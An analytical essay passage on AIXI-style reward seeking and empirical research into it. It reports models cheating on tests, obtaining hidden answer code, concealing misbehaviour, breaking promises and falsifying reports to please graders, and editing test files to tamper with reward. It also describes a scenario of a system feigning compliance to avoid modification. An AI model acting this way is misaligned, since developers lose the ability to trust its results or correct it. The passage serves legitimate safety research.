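Turner allowed in his essay that training on a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because every task would reinforce them, while skills specific to one task would be practised only occasionally. He has since become less sceptical, partly because language models have read about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. He still does not expect ordinary training alone to produce a reward optimizer.

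Cohen thinks part of the dispute is over the meaning of "reward". In the interview on Hear This Idea, he used the word for any observation that an agent treats as evidence about what it should be doing. In his video-game example, the agent has to watch the score on the screen and could then interfere with it. For a chatbot, the observation might be a user's praise. His argument is persuasive for an agent that has to discover its task from feedback, but a language model can usually read its task in an instruction and may be able to finish without further feedback.

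Cohen considers evolution a poor comparison because it is slow and acts only on lives that people have actually led. It has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training program could use a model of the world to simulate situations in which something that used to accompany reward no longer does, and correct the agent in advance. However, this would teach the agent to tamper only if the program rewarded tampering in those situations, which developers would presumably try to avoid.

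Considering only policy-gradient methods also does not settle whether conclusions about AIXI apply to trained systems. These methods can train a network that itself learns and plans as it runs, and that planning might aim at reward or at something else.

### Goals that diverge from the reward

Some researchers object that AIXI is of little use for studying alignment because its goal is part of its definition. The theory therefore explains little about how a trained network might acquire a goal its developers never intended, a problem known as inner misalignment.

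Defenders of AIXI reply that if a bad prior misled AIXI about the source of its rewards, it might behave like a system with the wrong goal. But AIXI would abandon the mistaken belief if its rewards contradicted it, whereas a trained system with a different goal could understand exactly where reward comes from and still not pursue it.

Wyeth takes this possibility seriously and describes three ways a system trained to get reward might end up pursuing something else.

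In the first case, the system moves from training to use. If rewards no longer change its weights, whatever it pursued during training may no longer make sense, and its behaviour could become unpredictable. In the second, the system becomes superintelligent, reflects on itself and stops caring about reward, perhaps because it sees reward as just another part of physics. It might keep earning reward for a while so that its developers don't modify it, then act against them at the first good opportunity. In the third, the system always cared about something other than reward, which went along with reward throughout training and early use until circumstances changed.

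After talking to Cohen, Wyeth became less worried about the second and especially the third. Training rewards a system for getting reward, and for almost nothing else, across a very wide range of tasks and several changes of setting. Researchers worry about neural networks because these systems apply what they have learned so well to new situations, and Wyeth suspects that networks which do this well enough will come to resemble AIXI. He asks why a new year that could change a system's goal wouldn't also ruin its abilities. Cohen makes a similar argument about a game agent that had always found a star on the right of the screen. If the agent kept going right after the star had moved, without considering that it might have the wrong goal, it would be less capable.

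Both arguments assume that a mistaken goal leads to a loss the agent can detect. If a system misjudges a bridge's strength, the bridge's collapse reveals the error, but no observation can show that a preference is false. Cohen's game agent can correct itself only if it still sees the score, and he accepts that agents in some experiments do not. Wyeth says he is still confused about the question, and that all these outcomes are dangerous by default. AIXI is most useful for analysing the danger from a system that does pursue its reward. The third possibility would undermine a safety plan that relied on the system pursuing its reward.

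### Reward as a message

A critic who commented on the announcement by AIXI Labs considers it plausible that somebody could define a series of reward-maximising agents that approaches AIXI. But the critic sees little reason to believe that the systems developers build with popular training methods will approach AIXI as they become more capable.

AIXI solves the problem of collecting the most reward, given a history of actions and percepts. In that problem, the reward doesn't have to convey what anyone wants. Developers use reward to bring about behaviour they want, so a training method is useful to them only if its reward still does that. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that advanced agents would take control of their reward. This doesn't surprise the critic, who holds that such agents ignore what developers meant the reward to convey because the problem they solve doesn't require them to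 consider it.

The paper also discusses assistance games, in which the agent tries to learn what a person wants. The critic thinks the paper combines an idealised learner with a very crude human signal. People learn what others want even though they know that everything they observe passes through their senses, so the critic doubts that the same knowledge would stop a machine from learning it.

Developers have mostly settled on training systems on text and then using reinforcement learning in separate episodes, with a fairly secure reward channel. A grader can judge an episode relatively easily, and the training on text may make the system's behavior elsewhere easier to predict. The critic expects this approach to last because it conveys what developers want, and thinks they could broaden it only if it still did so. The critic would be interested in a model in which each successive agent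 is better at learning what a person wants, but the last is as indifferent to the person's signals as AIXI.

This is a good reason not to assume that developers will scale up an AIXI-like agent. But they can reject a system only for failures they notice. If a system tampered with its reward and hid the evidence, its training would appear to have worked. A grader would also find it harder to judge a weeks-long project than a short programming exercise.

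AIXI Labs does not advocate using reinforcement learning to make language models more like AIXI, and would if anything argue against it. It plans to design safer variants of AIXI and transfer their features to agents built from language models.

### Cheating on tests

Experiments on language models can test parts of this dispute, but the same behaviour can have different causes. A model that exploits a loophole in a test may have learned a habit or misunderstood the task. It may also be aiming for the grader's approval, either as an end in itself or as a way to protect some other goal.

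METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on programming tasks. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software. METR defines cheating as trying to score better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model obtained hidden source code that described the expected answer.

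The estimate depends enormously on how METR scores those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not published |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tests. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

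The evaluation is strong evidence that the model exploits flawed tests, but much weaker evidence that it pursues reward as a goal. METR was testing the model, not training it, so cheating earned no training reward. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, which is consistent with the model sometimes taking its task to be passing the test by any means.

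OpenAI told METR about incidents during its internal use of the model, some of which involved attempts to conceal misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was visible enough for OpenAI to detect and report. METR would be more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

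A controlled study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, comes closer to testing motives. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. The researchers change those beliefs and check whether the behaviour changes to match.

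The researchers train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that prefers one way of writing a loop in a program and users who prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences are swapped. The researchers use documents instead of stating the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might recognise the prompt as a test and behave accordingly. They include the users' opposite preference because a model that learned only what the grader liked might infer that users liked it too.

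If $R$ is the rate at which a copy shows some behaviour $f$, their basic measure is

$$R(\text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{others do not})-R(\text{others prefer } f,\ \text{grader does not}).$$

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right one, although the model trained to please users still tended to side with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

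Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's model o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. The increase was clear on some sets and small or uncertain on others. The model's choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed comparatively little.

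Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use one editing tool, and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Stage of training | Promises broken if the grader rewards finished tasks | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
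|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, produced a similar pattern. The late model did more than exploit a flawed test, because it kept or broke its word depending on what it believed the grader rewarded. The results don't show that it valued reward for its own sake, since the definition deliberately covers both a model that wants approval as an end and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, as in Wyeth's second scenario. A model that broke its promise also finished its task, so it did not face Turner's choice between reward and the finished task.

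The evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend.

Højmark and colleagues cite related findings from Anthropic, where researchers monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during reinforcement learning. They found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Steering Claude Fable 5's internal activity away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, which suggests that attending to the grader had been helping it to score well. Both conditions in the simplified calculation, that such thoughts occur and that they raise reward,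 therefore seem to hold for some models.

### Tampering with the reward itself

AIXI would go beyond pleasing its grader and take control of the grader's output. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, trained two models on programming tasks in which automatic tests decided the reward. Both learned to edit the test files, a small-scale form of reward tampering. But training could have taught this as a habit, because edits that worked earned a reward and so became more common.

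Højmark and colleagues found a broader change in these models. They measured how much a belief about which loop style the grader preferred changed the style each model used on short Python tasks. Averaged over three comparisons, the shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the model based on gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing tests would not explain the increase.

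In an earlier experiment, in 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on tasks that led it gradually towards modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials, which he regards as support for his view. Cohen's argument is about much more advanced agents, so a low rate of tampering in a 2024 model does little to refute it.

Turner has said that he would be proved wrong about ordinary training if a system chose a higher reward signal over a finished task more than 70 per cent of the time, in varied settings, and tried to influence the signal itself. On tasks that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late o3 models took final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of runs. In one transcript the researchers selected, a user asks for an odd number, but the late model gives an even one because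 data attached to the task show that the grader rewards even numbers. The model chose the reward over the task but did not tamper with the grader.
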